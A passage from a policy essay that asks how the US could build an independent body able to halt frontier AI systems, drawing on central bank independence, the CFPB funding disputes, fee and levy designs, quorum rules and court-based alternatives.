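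In rich countries, limits on lending to the government accounted for the link between the legal index and inflation. The rules on appointing and dismissing governors made no significant difference, a result that the Congressional Research Service says researchers tended to neglect. This does not prove that removal protection is useless, because rich countries seldom dismissed their governors in those decades and the data could hardly show what happens when they do. But of the central bank protections that an AI body could copy, job security has the weakest evidence behind it.

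Low inflation and independence may also share a cause. If voters or banks in a country hate inflation, they may demand both an independent central bank and the careful budgets that keep prices stable. Many Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and they might have insisted on low inflation however their central bank was set up. Inflation can also influence independence. Across 154 countries between 1972 and 2017, changes to central bank laws tended to follow periods of high inflation, and inflation might have come down anyway.

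Political pressure on central banks is closer to what an AI body would face than anything a legal index measures. Carola Binder estimated in 2018, from written accounts of events, that about ten percent of central banks face such pressure on average, and found that it was associated with higher and more persistent inflation. Here too, the association may arise because politicians press hardest when the economy is in trouble. Overall, independence probably helps to control inflation, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the evidence gives little information about protection from dismissal alone.

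### The Bank of England

A body can be independent without setting its own goal. The economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguish goal independence, the freedom to choose the aim, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose only the means. The Congressional Research Service reports that when they compared rich countries, they found no consistent link between goal independence and inflation.

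The Bank of England has only instrument independence, which means it chooses how to pursue a goal that the government sets. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury defines price stability and must restate the definition at least once a year. Since 2003 the definition has been 2 percent inflation. A nine-member committee votes on the interest rate that should meet that target, and the Treasury has no vote.

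The Act also gives the Treasury a reserve power to direct the Bank on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances", after consulting the governor. The Treasury must do this through an order put before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months even if they do. No government used this power in its first 25 years, even when inflation passed 11 percent in 2022.

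An override may well strengthen the Bank's independence, because a minister who thinks the Bank is making a terrible mistake can stop it lawfully and so has less excuse for pressuring its officials in private. Using the power is also embarrassing, because everyone can see who took the decision. Tucker's principles for delegation, reprinted in Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, would allow such overrides only if the law states them explicitly and politicians use them openly.

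### The European Central Bank and the Latvian governor

The European Central Bank, which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, has much stronger protection. Its independence is written into the European Union's treaties, which the member states can change only unanimously. Members of its Executive Board serve a single, non-renewable term of eight years. *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice* (Smits, 2020) explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a board member, and only at the request of the bank's governing bodies, so politicians have no part in the process. The member must no longer meet the conditions for the job or must have committed serious misconduct.

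National governments have more say over the governors of their own central banks, who also sit on the council that decides euro interest rates. A government can dismiss a governor only on the same two grounds, and the governor or the European Central Bank can challenge the dismissal directly in the Court of Justice. No case tested this rule for 25 years.

On 19 February 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption office barred Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of Latvia's central bank, from carrying out his duties while it investigated him for bribery. He and the European Central Bank both sued. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019), the judges first held that even a temporary ban counts as removal from office. Otherwise, a government could get round the protection against dismissal by suspending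 a governor instead.

The judges then required Latvia to show "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct, though not to prove a crime. Latvia's written arguments contained no evidence, and neither did the supporting documents it sent after the Court's president asked for them at the hearing. The Court annulled the ban on 26 February 2019, and The Baltic Times' *Rimsevics returns to work at Bank of Latvia* (2019) reports that Rimsevics was back at work the next morning.

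In December 2023 a Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs and sentenced him to six years in prison, according to The Baltic Times' *First instance court slaps real jail term on former central bank president* (2023). Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the verdict on 1 September 2026. Rimšēvičs denies the charges.

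The conviction does not make the 2019 judgment wrong, because the judges could only weigh the evidence Latvia gave them. But a rule that stops a government from removing an honest official on thin evidence will sometimes keep a dishonest one in office until the government produces more. That risk is probably worth accepting for a body that can halt AI, since the President or a company could gain a great deal from a well-timed accusation.

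The European rule is also stricter than the one that has protected Lisa Cook so far, because judges considered the lack of evidence against Rimšēvičs, while no court has yet examined the evidence in her case. The judges were still slow, and Rimšēvičs lost a year of his term. A law could do better by keeping an official in post until a court has examined the evidence, unless she might obstruct the investigation. The Court of Justice accepted that suspension may be necessary to prevent such obstruction.

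### How far an AI halt resembles an interest rate

A government that promises to halt AI at a threshold faces almost exactly the flood-plain problem. The promise is easy to make while the threshold is far away. By the time a system reaches it, companies have built the data centres, customers rely on their products, and a rival country may be close behind. A halt would then do far more harm than the government expected when it made the promise. Companies that foresee this will invest as if the halt will never come, and their investment will make a halt more harmful still. If they believed the promise, they would have a reason to put more money into systems that stay below the threshold.

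Reputation helps a halting body less than it helps a central bank control inflation. A central bank sets interest rates several times a year, so people soon learn whether it does what it says it will. A halting body may face a serious test only once. In Barro and Gordon's model, a policymaker who has no future dealings with the public has no reason to keep a promise that has become inconvenient.

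So the commitment problem is real, and probably worse than the one central banks solve. The rest of the comparison gives much less support for copying them.

| | Interest rates | An AI halt |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Lower unemployment for a while | Profits, useful products and a lead over rivals |
| Gain from breaking a promise that nobody believed | None | Possibly large |
| Frequency of decisions | Every few weeks | Rare, perhaps only one |
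| Measure of success | Inflation, published monthly | None agreed |
| Correcting a mistake | Change the rate at the next meeting | Lift the halt, though the lost time is gone |
| Who bears the cost | Borrowers and workers across the economy | A few companies and the people who would have used their systems |

The second row matters most. In the inflation model, discretion is bad because it raises inflation without creating jobs, since everyone foresees the extra inflation. A country therefore loses nothing by giving up that discretion. But an AI system that finds new medicines will find them even if everyone foresaw that the government would back down from a halt, so a country that binds itself to a halt may be giving up something valuable.

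A politician might also be right not to order a halt when the threshold is reached. Researchers may have found better safeguards since the promise was made, or learned that the threshold was too low. The simple inflation model leaves out such discoveries. The closest equivalent is Rogoff's supply shocks, which are his reason for not appointing a central banker who cares only about inflation. AI has produced many surprises, so an official who would halt every system on the slightest doubt could do real harm.

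The missing measure of success undermines Tucker's account of why officials keep to their mandate. Tucker himself warns that promising something vague is "hardly commitment at all". When no disaster follows a decision, nobody can tell whether halting a system prevented one, or whether clearing it was good judgment or luck, so outsiders can't respect officials for doing a good job. The only mistake that everyone would notice is clearing a system that then causes a catastrophe, so officials who care about their reputations would probably be too cautious.

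Central banks also work to prevent financial crises, which is more like halting AI than setting interest rates is. Crises are rare, much of the evidence is confidential, and the decisions fall on individual companies. The European Central Bank can withdraw the licence of any bank in the euro area, which is about the closest a central bank comes to issuing a halt order. Money and Banking argues that this work is harder to monitor than monetary policy, but that the officials doing it still need independence. That is a more encouraging precedent for an AI body than interest rates, but bank supervisors can learn from many past bank failures, and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

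### Tucker's criteria

In an essay for The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker argues that the best reason to shield officials from politics is to make a promise credible, and that the promise must have wide support. He rejects a common argument for an independent AI regulator, that the subject is too technical for politicians. He points out that experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to someone voters can remove.

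Tucker sets seven conditions, and an AI halt clearly meets one of them, the need for a credible commitment. Another condition is that society's preferences are stable and concern a major harm. Nobody campaigns for more financial crises, he writes, but voters are badly split over environmental policy. AI resembles both cases. No one wants a system that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, but Trump and Sanders disagree completely about whether to slow AI down. A body might therefore pass this test if it had a short list of catastrophes to prevent, but it would fail if it had a general duty to keep AI development at a safe pace.

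A third condition is a goal that the law can specify. A limit on the computation used in training is specific, but computation is only a rough measure of danger. A ban on systems that "greatly accelerate" AI research is closer to the real worry but much too vague. The body's tools must also be likely to work. A halt order should stop an American company, but it won't stop a foreign one. Finally, there must be experts outside the body who can judge its performance, and many of the people who best understand frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

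Tucker also wants a legislature that can supervise the body and a society whose respect its officials value. Members of Congress would need access to confidential test results to supervise an AI body. Its officials might care less about society's respect if they hope to move to a very well-paid job at an AI company.

The hardest condition to meet is that unelected officials should not make big choices about society's values, the balance of political power, or who gains and loses. Halting the leading AI system could involve all three. It would cost one company billions of dollars, help its competitors, and perhaps change which country leads in a technology with military uses.

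These failures do not by themselves rule out independence. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book, calls the criteria demanding and "perhaps rarely satisfied", and notes that Tucker admits legislators hardly ever specify a clear goal. Money and Banking finds that even the Federal Reserve does not fully meet the criteria. They are more useful for deciding which parts of the job to give to unelected officials than as a pass-or-fail test.

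There is a case for giving an AI body something like the Bank of England's position. Congress would choose the dangers, set the thresholds and require a halt when a system crosses one. The independent body would decide only whether a particular system has crossed it. People whom voters can remove would then make the main trade-off between gains and losses, and outside experts could check the body's findings against published tests. Some discretion would remain, because somebody must still judge what a test result means.

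Tucker recommends a committee whose members have equal votes and long, staggered terms, with more than one politician involved in choosing them. He also advises against letting the body bring criminal prosecutions or impose ruinous fines. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would instead put a single Secretary in charge, and its "corporate death penalty" would go against his advice on penalties if the agency itself could impose it.

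Tucker also insists on job security, which after *Slaughter* Congress can probably no longer give to members of a body that issues halt orders. Features that work without job security are therefore more valuable. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress set simple rules for economic policy, so that any departure is obvious, and that changes to the rules take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. For AI, Congress could apply such a delay only to changes that loosen a threshold. A president and a friendly Congress could then not raise the threshold the week before a favoured system crossed it, but they could still tighten it quickly after bad news. They could repeal the delay, but only by publicly passing a law.

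The British override is also worth copying, but with different timing. The Treasury's order takes effect before Parliament votes on it, which is tolerable because a month of bad interest rates does limited damage. If a president could lift a halt at once, the company might release the system that day, and if it published the system for anyone to download, nobody could take it back. An override for AI should therefore start with a waiting period, in which the president publishes the reasons and Congress has time to pass a law blocking the override. The halt should also stay in force if the body loses its members. Otherwise, a president could end the halt by dismissing them instead of using the override.

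## Can independent funding keep such a body working?

A halt order can stay in force even if the body that issued it has no leaders, but the body needs testers, computers and lawyers to issue another. Politicians who cannot dismiss its leaders can still stop its work by cutting off its funding.

Under the Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only under an appropriation. Congress funds most agencies one year at a time, so it can weaken an agency without passing any measure against it. From fiscal 2014 to 2022 it gave the National Labor Relations Board the same $274 million every year, while inflation cut that sum's purchasing power by nearly a fifth. If Congress passes no budget, most of the agency closes. During the 43-day government shutdown of autumn 2025, the labour board stopped handling cases, while the Federal Reserve, which does not depend on annual appropriations, stayed open.

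Congress can also attach conditions to the money. Since 2015 its budget laws have barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from finishing a rule that would make companies disclose their political spending. A similar clause could forbid an AI body from spending money to halt systems the military uses. The body's leaders would keep their jobs and legal powers but could not pay anyone to use those powers on those systems.

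Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president can ask Congress to cancel spending it has already approved, and can withhold the money for 45 days while Congress decides. In late August 2025, Trump asked to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, so close to the end of the budget year that the money would expire before the 45 days were up. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, considers this tactic illegal, but the Supreme Court let him keep about $4 billion frozen while a lawsuit over the money continued. An AI body that depends on yearly funding could lose part of its budget the same way every September.

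### Five ways to pay for a regulator

| Arrangement | Example | Approximate yearly budget | Who sets the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Federal Trade Commission | $426 million (2024) | Congress |
| Industry fees that pass through Congress | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $944 million (2024), more than four-fifths of it from fees | Congress |
| Assessments outside the yearly budget | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | More than $1 billion | The agency's head |
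| Draw on another body's income | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | At most about $446 million (2025 figures, after that year's cut) | The director, up to a cap |
| Self-set budget | Federal Reserve Board | About $1 billion (2023) | The board |

Charging fees does not by itself free a regulator from Congress. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges each operating reactor more than $5 million a year and bills most applicants roughly $300 for each hour its staff spend on their case. But it can spend only what Congress appropriates each year, and the fees go to the Treasury to repay most of that money.

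The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charges them fees based on their size and can spend the money without a yearly vote by Congress. This makes its funding independent, but the President can still dismiss the Comptroller. After *Slaughter*, Congress can probably give a body that issues halt orders no more independence than this.

The Federal Reserve has the most freedom. Its income comes mainly from interest on government securities, and its board charges its own costs to the twelve regional Reserve Banks. The Supreme Court listed "a budget free of congressional control" among the features that distance the Fed from ordinary politics. An AI body could not copy this directly because it would have no government securities to earn interest on. It could instead take a share of another institution's income, an arrangement Congress tried in 2010 with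 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

### A draw on the Federal Reserve

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress concluded that regulators had been slow to act on mortgage abuses partly because their funding was unreliable. The Senate Banking Committee called funding outside the yearly appropriations process "absolutely essential to the independent operations of any financial regulator". Congress therefore required the Federal Reserve to use its "combined earnings" to pay the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau whatever its director found "reasonably necessary", up to a cap. The director would have to ask Congress only for money above the cap.

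Trade groups for payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans, disliked the bureau's rules and challenged this funding arrangement in court. They argued that money the bureau could draw indefinitely did not count as money appropriated by Congress. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024).

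Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation needs only a stated source and a stated purpose. He relied partly on the Constitution's two-year limit on army appropriations, which would be unnecessary if every appropriation had to be short. He also cited the first Congress, which let the Customs Service and the Post Office fund themselves from the fees and commissions they collected, with no end date.

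The lenders objected that the bureau chose the amount of its own funding. Thomas answered that early Congresses often voted "sums not exceeding" a limit and left the rest to officials. The lenders also warned that Congress could now fund every civilian agency this way and free the executive from any financial check. Thomas replied that the appropriations clause requires only a source and a purpose, and that it is not the only basis for Congress's power over money.

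Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch. *Supreme Court rejects broad challenge to consumer watchdog CFPB* (Stars and Stripes, 2024) reports that Justice Kagan and three others from the majority added that such funding arrangements had continued throughout American history and that the "essentials" of the CFPB's "are nothing new". Congress could therefore almost certainly give an AI body its own permanent funding.

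### Congress cuts the cap

The ruling upheld the bureau's funding, but Congress could still change it. In July 2025, Congress lowered the bureau's funding cap from 12 to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses, which reduced the 2025 maximum from about $823 million to about $446 million.

Most laws need 60 votes out of 100 in the Senate to overcome determined opposition. Republicans made this cut through budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending laws that needs only a simple majority, and the bill passed 51 to 50 with the Vice President's casting vote. Permanent funding for an AI body could be cut the same way, so it might not protect the body from a narrow hostile majority. All 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee have since backed a bill to restore the funding and lock it in (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*),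 but a later majority could undo that too.

The cut still left the bureau with hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but the man in charge of the bureau was a bigger threat.

### A director who would not ask

On 7 February 2025 Trump made Russell Vought, his budget director, the bureau's acting head. The next day Vought asked the Federal Reserve for $0 for the coming quarter, saying the bureau could run on its reserves. According to the employees' union, he also told staff to stop work, closed the headquarters and fired seventy people. In March a judge ordered him to stop dismantling the bureau while the union's lawsuit continued. In October Vought said in an interview that he was working to "close down the agency" and would succeed within a few months. This account comes from Judge Edward Davila's *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for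 the Northern District of California.

By November the reserves had run out, and Vought had a new reason not to ask the Federal Reserve for more. Since late 2022 the Federal Reserve had been paying banks more interest on their deposits than it earned on its securities. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, advised him that "combined earnings" meant profits, and that a Federal Reserve without profits could not pay the bureau. Banking Dive reports that the bureau then warned a court of a "potential lapse in appropriations". Vought asked Congress for the money instead, and government lawyers admitted they did not know whether Congress would provide it.

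Reading "earnings" as profit fits a central bank badly, though business dictionaries often define it that way. The Federal Reserve can run a loss and still pay its bills, because it records the shortfall and makes it up from later income. It had kept paying the bureau throughout its loss-making years, and its chair, Jerome Powell, had told Congress that the law clearly required this. The bureau had argued in court in 2024 that "earnings" meant income.

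Davila also found, more basically, that nothing in the law allowed the bureau's director to decide how much the Federal Reserve had earned. Government lawyers had conceded that the Federal Reserve was best placed to judge. The administration's reading would also have cut off the bureau's funding during economic upheavals, when consumers might need the bureau most.

In January 2026 the administration argued that the lawsuit was pointless because the Federal Reserve was profitable again. Its evidence was that the Fed's accumulated shortfall had shrunk by about 0.05 percent, from $243.818 billion to $243.700 billion. On that reading, a small change in another institution's accounts could determine whether a regulator stayed open.

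### What the courts restored

Three judges rejected the bureau's refusal to ask for money. Judge Amy Berman Jackson in Washington ruled first, on 30 December 2025, finding in the union's case that her earlier order required the bureau to request funds. Ten days later, Vought asked for $145 million, enough to last through March, but said he disagreed with her. The bureau did not appeal her decision, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026). Davila ruled against the administration in March 2026.

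The last ruling came in September, in a case that 22 state attorneys general had brought in Oregon. The judge held that refusing to request funds for the CFPB was unlawful and breached the separation of powers, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026). The policy had "almost shuttered the consumer watchdog" but was already suspended by then, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*.

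The union also held off mass layoffs. In June 2026 the full appeals court in Washington declined to let the administration dismiss a large part of the staff. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) puts the planned cut at nearly two-thirds of the workforce, while Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* puts it at around half of the remaining staff. In July the bureau and the union agreed to freeze the layoffs, and a judge approved the deal. But the freeze lasts only until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

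That could happen soon. Vought's time as acting director ended on 1 August, and Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, took over. Trump has nominated Brian Johnson, a former deputy director, and a Senate committee approved him on a party-line vote in September. In early December the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still urging senators to confirm him (*Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director*, 2026).

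The bureau has its money and most of its remaining staff, but it does little of its former work. In *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson*, Sweet (2026) described it in June as largely inoperable since Trump's return, with much of its recent activity aimed at undoing its earlier work.

### Can a court make a regulator regulate?

Independent funding helped the bureau survive. The money was available, the law required the Federal Reserve to transfer it, and outsiders could ask a judge to enforce the director's obligations under the arrangement. If the bureau had depended on yearly appropriations, its opponents in Congress could have cut off its funding just by leaving it out of a budget.

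But independent funding could not ensure that the bureau's head wanted to use it. Davila ordered Vought to keep requesting "the amount determined by the Director to be reasonably necessary", which still lets the director choose the amount. A director who wanted the bureau to do very little could request very little money, and a judge would then have to decide how many investigators a regulator needs. Judges are reluctant to do that, and they are even less likely to tell an official which companies to investigate.

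This weakness would be worse for a body that could halt frontier AI. The consumer bureau's critics wanted it to do less, so every month of inactivity gave them part of what they wanted. A president who wanted an AI system on the market might need the body to be inactive for only a few weeks. The first ruling against the Justice Department's advice came almost two months after the advice, and that was in a case where a judge had already forbidden Vought to shut the bureau down.

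Congress could close part of this gap by making the payment automatic. The House of Representatives passed a version of the 2010 law that would have required the Federal Reserve to transfer a sum equal to 10 percent of its expenses, without anyone having to decide how much was necessary. Congress instead adopted the Senate's version, which left the gap that Vought later exploited. With automatic payments, he could still have left the money unspent, but he could not have claimed that there was none.

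The law could also give the body duties with deadlines, such as testing each new system within 60 days and publishing the results. A judge can much more easily tell whether a report has been published than whether a regulator is trying hard enough. A duty to publish can also give outsiders the right to sue. In the California case, the three nonprofit groups that sued Vought had that right because the law required the bureau to publish data on mortgages and complaints, and they relied on those data. An AI law that requires public test results would give researchers, and perhaps rival developers, a similar right.

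### Living on fees from the companies it may stop

Suppose Congress gives an AI body a budget of $400 million a year, collected from four developers, each of which pays $100 million while its most capable system is in use. The body's income would fall to $300 million if it halted one of these systems, $200 million if it halted two, and nothing if it halted all four.

The body's costs would not fall as fast as its income. Suppose that salaries, offices and rented computers cost $300 million and cannot be cut quickly. The body could afford to lose the income from one halt, but a second would leave it $100 million short. Its workload would probably grow at the same time, because halted companies sue, submit new safeguards and ask for more tests. Officials who knew these figures would have a reason to clear the second system even if no politician pressured them.

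The law could make the two companies still operating cover the gap, but each would then pay $200 million, twice as much as before, for a halt they did not cause. The nuclear industry has had a milder version of this problem. As plants closed, the commission had to spread its costs over fewer reactors, and in 2019 Congress capped the yearly fee for each one.

A regulator that depends on a few large payers may be reluctant to act against them. Until 2011 the Office of Thrift Supervision regulated American savings banks and lived on their fees, and some lenders could choose between it and other regulators. A Senate investigation found that Washington Mutual provided 12 to 15 percent of the office's income. The office repeatedly noted problems with the bank's lending but did little about them, and in 2008 the bank became the largest to fail in American history. The fees may not have caused the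 leniency, since regulators with other sources of income also missed the crisis. But each developer in the example would provide a larger share, 25 percent, and could threaten to train its next system abroad.

A simple fix is to charge developers for holding a licence instead of for operating. A nuclear plant that the commission has temporarily shut keeps its licence and still owes its yearly fee. If halted developers went on paying, the body in the example would keep its $400 million after two halts. The large developers could easily afford it, since $100 million is about 0.01 percent of Anthropic's 2026 valuation. A small developer with a single product might go bankrupt, though. Any developer could also give up its licence if it expected a permanent halt. The law could reduce that risk by basing each year's fee on the computation a company used over the previous three years, so that it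 would owe money for some time after stopping.

### A reserve fund or a levy on chips

A reserve fund would cover the losses that remain. With $400 million in reserve, the body in the example could cover a yearly shortfall of $200 million for two years. Saving that much through a 10 percent surcharge on fees would take ten years, which is far too slow for AI, so Congress would have to provide most of the money at the start. Congress would then be setting aside a large sum that the body might never need, and a later Congress short of money could take it back.

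The consumer bureau's reserves, which were meant to protect it, also gave Vought his first excuse for requesting no money, because the law required the director to take leftover funds into account. An AI law should therefore let the body use its reserve only when fee income falls below a set level, and should require normal payments to continue in the meantime.

A levy on computing hardware would make the body's income depend less on whether it orders a halt. If American buyers spent $200 billion a year on advanced AI chips, a levy of 0.2 percent would raise the whole $400 million. Companies would pay when they bought the chips, so a later order to stop a system would not reduce the body's income that year. The levy would also have many more than four payers, making it harder for any one of them to threaten the budget.

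The levy has its own drawbacks. A long halt would reduce demand for chips, and if sales fell by a quarter the body would lose $100 million a year. Its officials would still have some interest in the industry's growth, though a weaker one than under the four-company fee. A university that bought the same chips to model the climate would help pay to supervise AI systems it has nothing to do with. Companies could avoid the charge by building their new data centres abroad, although at 0.2 percent few would bother.

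Somebody would also have to define an advanced AI chip. Chips change every year or two, so a fixed definition in the law would soon be out of date, while a flexible one would invite reinterpretation, as happened when the Justice Department reinterpreted "combined earnings". Congress could guard against this by guaranteeing a minimum payment from the Treasury whenever the levy brings in too little. Under the 2024 ruling, it could make that guarantee permanent by naming the Treasury as the source of the money and the body's work as its purpose. The guarantee would still depend on the Treasury making the payment, and the President can remove the Treasury Secretary at will.

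## Which protections can still be written into US law?

Secure funding keeps a body's testers and lawyers at work, but after *Slaughter* the President can probably dismiss the people who direct them. The ruling covers officials who exercise executive power, and some of a halting body's four acts, which range from setting a threshold to enforcing an order, seem more executive than others.

### A halt order under the ruling

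Congress can set a threshold itself by writing a figure such as 10^26 operations into a statute. That is ordinary legislation and does not depend on an official. But a body that can change the figure, or decide what "greatly accelerate" means, is writing binding rules. Chief Justice Roberts listed writing such rules first among the Federal Trade Commission's executive powers. One of his examples in the Supreme Court's opinion is close to setting a threshold, because the commission decides when a website must get "verifiable parental consent" before it collects children's data.

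Issuing a halt order and enforcing it are the easiest acts to classify, because both resemble powers of the trade commission that Roberts counted as executive. A halt order, like the commission's orders, requires a private company to comply under threat of penalties. A lawsuit against a company that disobeys is like the lawsuits the commission brings.

The finding is harder because, if it binds the company, it resembles the in-house cases in which the commission decides whether someone has broken the law. Supporters could reply that testing a system is technical work and gives the tester no power over anyone, but that is true only if the result has no automatic consequences.

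Roberts left room for work of this kind by citing *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case about the original Federal Election Commission. Congressional leaders had chosen most of the commission's voting members. The Court held that people chosen this way could not sue or write rules, but could gather information and report it, as a committee of Congress might.

The boundary is unclear because Roberts also mentioned investigations when describing how the trade commission enforces its rules. An inspector who tests a system to prepare a halt order may therefore count as executive, while one who runs the same test to inform Congress probably does not. A body that issues halt orders could hardly avoid the ruling by calling itself a laboratory. The remaining designs either divide the four acts among different people or discourage the President from dismissing officials.

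### Quorum and supermajority rules

Congress can still decide how many members a commission needs in order to act. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules of procedure for agencies, and the Service lists quorum and supermajority requirements among the options Congress still has. In *Commission Quorums*, Bednar and Phillips (2026) examined 76 federal commissions and found that the statutes of 28 require a fixed number of members for a quorum, while the statutes of 35 contain no quorum rule.

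One useful proposal is a bipartisan quorum, which would prevent a commission from acting unless its current members included people from at least two parties. The usual cap on seats for one party does not achieve this, since a president can respect the cap and leave the other seats empty. In July 2026 neither of the main regulators of financial markets had a Democratic member, according to Arnold & Porter's *The End of For-Cause Removal?* (2026). Under a bipartisan quorum, a president who dismissed every member from the other party would stop the commission from acting until the Senate confirmed a replacement. The president couldn't fill the gap with temporary appointees, because the law that allows them for departments does not cover commissions.

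In The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies*, Phillips argues that a quorum rule survives *Slaughter* because it protects nobody's job. He is probably right about a plain numerical quorum. A bipartisan quorum is more open to challenge, since Roberts wrote that Congress may not "saddle" a president with people he cannot work with, and a president could argue that the rule does this indirectly. The best answer is that the Senate's power to reject nominees already limits his choice in much the same way.

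But if the body has to vote before it can stop a system, a strict quorum lets a president who opposes a halt prevent one. He can dismiss enough members to break the quorum and then nominate nobody. Such a gap can last a long time, and the labour board went eleven months without a quorum. A supermajority rule has a similar flaw, because if a halt needs four votes out of five, any two members can block it.

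The problem largely disappears if the strict rule applies only to approving systems. A statute could ban the release of any system above the threshold until four of five commissioners approve it. A president with three loyal commissioners would then need a fourth vote to release a system he favours. If he dismissed the other two, the remaining three could not approve it, and it would stay off the market. Halting a system already in use could require only a majority of the members in office.

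The Federal Reserve's voting rule has an exception that an AI body should avoid. Some of the Fed board's decisions need five votes out of seven, but when fewer than five governors are in office, a unanimous vote of those remaining is enough. This works well when seats are empty by accident, but if the President could dismiss an AI body's members at will, he could remove everyone except his allies, who could then approve any system by unanimous vote. Such an exception would be safer for halts than for approvals. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has a milder version, which lets two members act for six months after a vacancy leaves only two.

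Even the one-sided rule has weak points. A president could nominate someone from the other party who shares his views on AI, and a friendly Senate could confirm the choice. He could also tell the Justice Department not to enforce the ban. Any two commissioners could keep a safe system off the market, so its developer would need a way to challenge a refusal in court.

Bednar and Phillips propose that if a commission loses its quorum anyway, decisions by the agency's administrative judges should become final, and the losing party could go straight to a federal court. A company could no longer postpone a halt by appealing to a board that cannot meet. They also argue that a dismissal that destroys a quorum may breach the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and that courts could block the dismissal until the Senate had confirmed a successor. They made this argument before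 *Slaughter*, and a Court that treats removal at will as part of the Constitution's design is unlikely to accept it.

### Fact-finders who work for Congress

Congress already has an independent agency of the kind Roberts would still allow, the Government Accountability Office. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a 15-year term. The President nominates the Comptroller General from a list that congressional leaders recommend, but cannot dismiss him. Congress can remove him by impeachment or by a joint resolution that gives one of several causes, such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. A similar office, whose head the President could not fire, could test AI systems and publish the results.

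The Supreme Court set the limits of this design in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). In 1985 Congress had passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a maximum federal deficit for each of the next several years, falling to zero in 1991. If the projected deficit exceeded the maximum by more than a set margin, the Act required automatic spending cuts. The budget offices of the President and Congress would each estimate the deficit and calculate the cuts. The Comptroller General would review their figures and report his own conclusions. The President then had to order exactly the cuts in that report.

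This is almost the same mechanism as an automatic halt, in which an expert measures something and compares it with a limit in the law, and a binding order follows. Chief Justice Warren Burger rejected the argument by the Act's defenders that the Comptroller General's task was essentially mechanical. The Comptroller General had to judge facts and interpret the statute, and his answer bound the President, so he was executing the law. Burger concluded that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the law. Because officials obey whoever can dismiss them, it made no difference that Congress was unlikely to use its power.

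*Bowsher* and *Slaughter* together leave Congress very little room to protect the people who make a binding finding. Their role is unconstitutional under *Bowsher* if Congress can remove them, and a law that lets the President remove them only for cause probably fails under *Slaughter*. Congress's own experts may announce that a system can help someone build a biological weapon, but their announcement can't itself halt the system.

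A statute could still force a decision by requiring both houses of Congress to vote, within days of any finding of danger and without amendments, on a resolution to halt the system. The President could veto the resolution, though. An affected company could also object that the Constitution forbids Congress from punishing a named party without a trial, so the resolution would have to describe a dangerous capability rather than name a company.

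A hostile president could also obstruct the office less openly, for example by denying it classified information about weapons, which its testers would need to judge some of the worst risks. If a developer refused access to its system, the Justice Department could decline to prosecute, although the Senate can already ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas against private companies. The office would also have little protection from Congress itself, which in 1995 stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, a respected source of scientific advice.

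### Judges

Federal judges serve for life, and no president can dismiss them. Congress could therefore give a court the power to order the halt. The law would forbid the release of systems with certain capabilities, someone would bring a case, and a judge would hear the evidence and order the company to stop. Courts already issue such orders within days when a delay would cause serious harm. Judges know little about AI, but they can appoint technical experts to advise them.

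A federal court can only decide disputes that others bring to it, so it can't go looking for dangerous systems. If only the Justice Department may sue, a president who wants a system released can prevent any case. Congress could respond by allowing other people to sue. *Congress Must Stand Up to the Supreme Court's Attacks on Independent Agencies* (2025) recommends this for laws that only an agency can now enforce, using employment law as its model. Soon after Trump removed two Democrats from the commission that handles job discrimination, the commission dropped all its cases on behalf of transgender workers, but workers may still file their own lawsuits once the commission has reviewed their claims.

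Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury or face one soon. A member of the public who fears a future catastrophe has no injury as obvious as that of a worker who has lost her job. A rival developer might qualify more easily if it obeyed the threshold and lost sales to a company that ignored it. However, the rival would be poorly suited to protecting public safety, because it would also have a reason to sue over harmless systems.

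Congress might prefer a specialised court like the Tax Court, whose judges serve fixed terms and may be removed only for cause. Roberts expressly left the question of such courts undecided. An AI court would have the best chance of being upheld if it only heard companies' challenges to decisions by others, as the Tax Court hears taxpayers' challenges to their bills. A court that opened its own investigations would look much like the Federal Trade Commission. Justice Gorsuch, who wants to move disputes from agencies to judges and juries, would probably prefer an ordinary court to a new tribunal outside the regular judiciary.

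### Officials below the top

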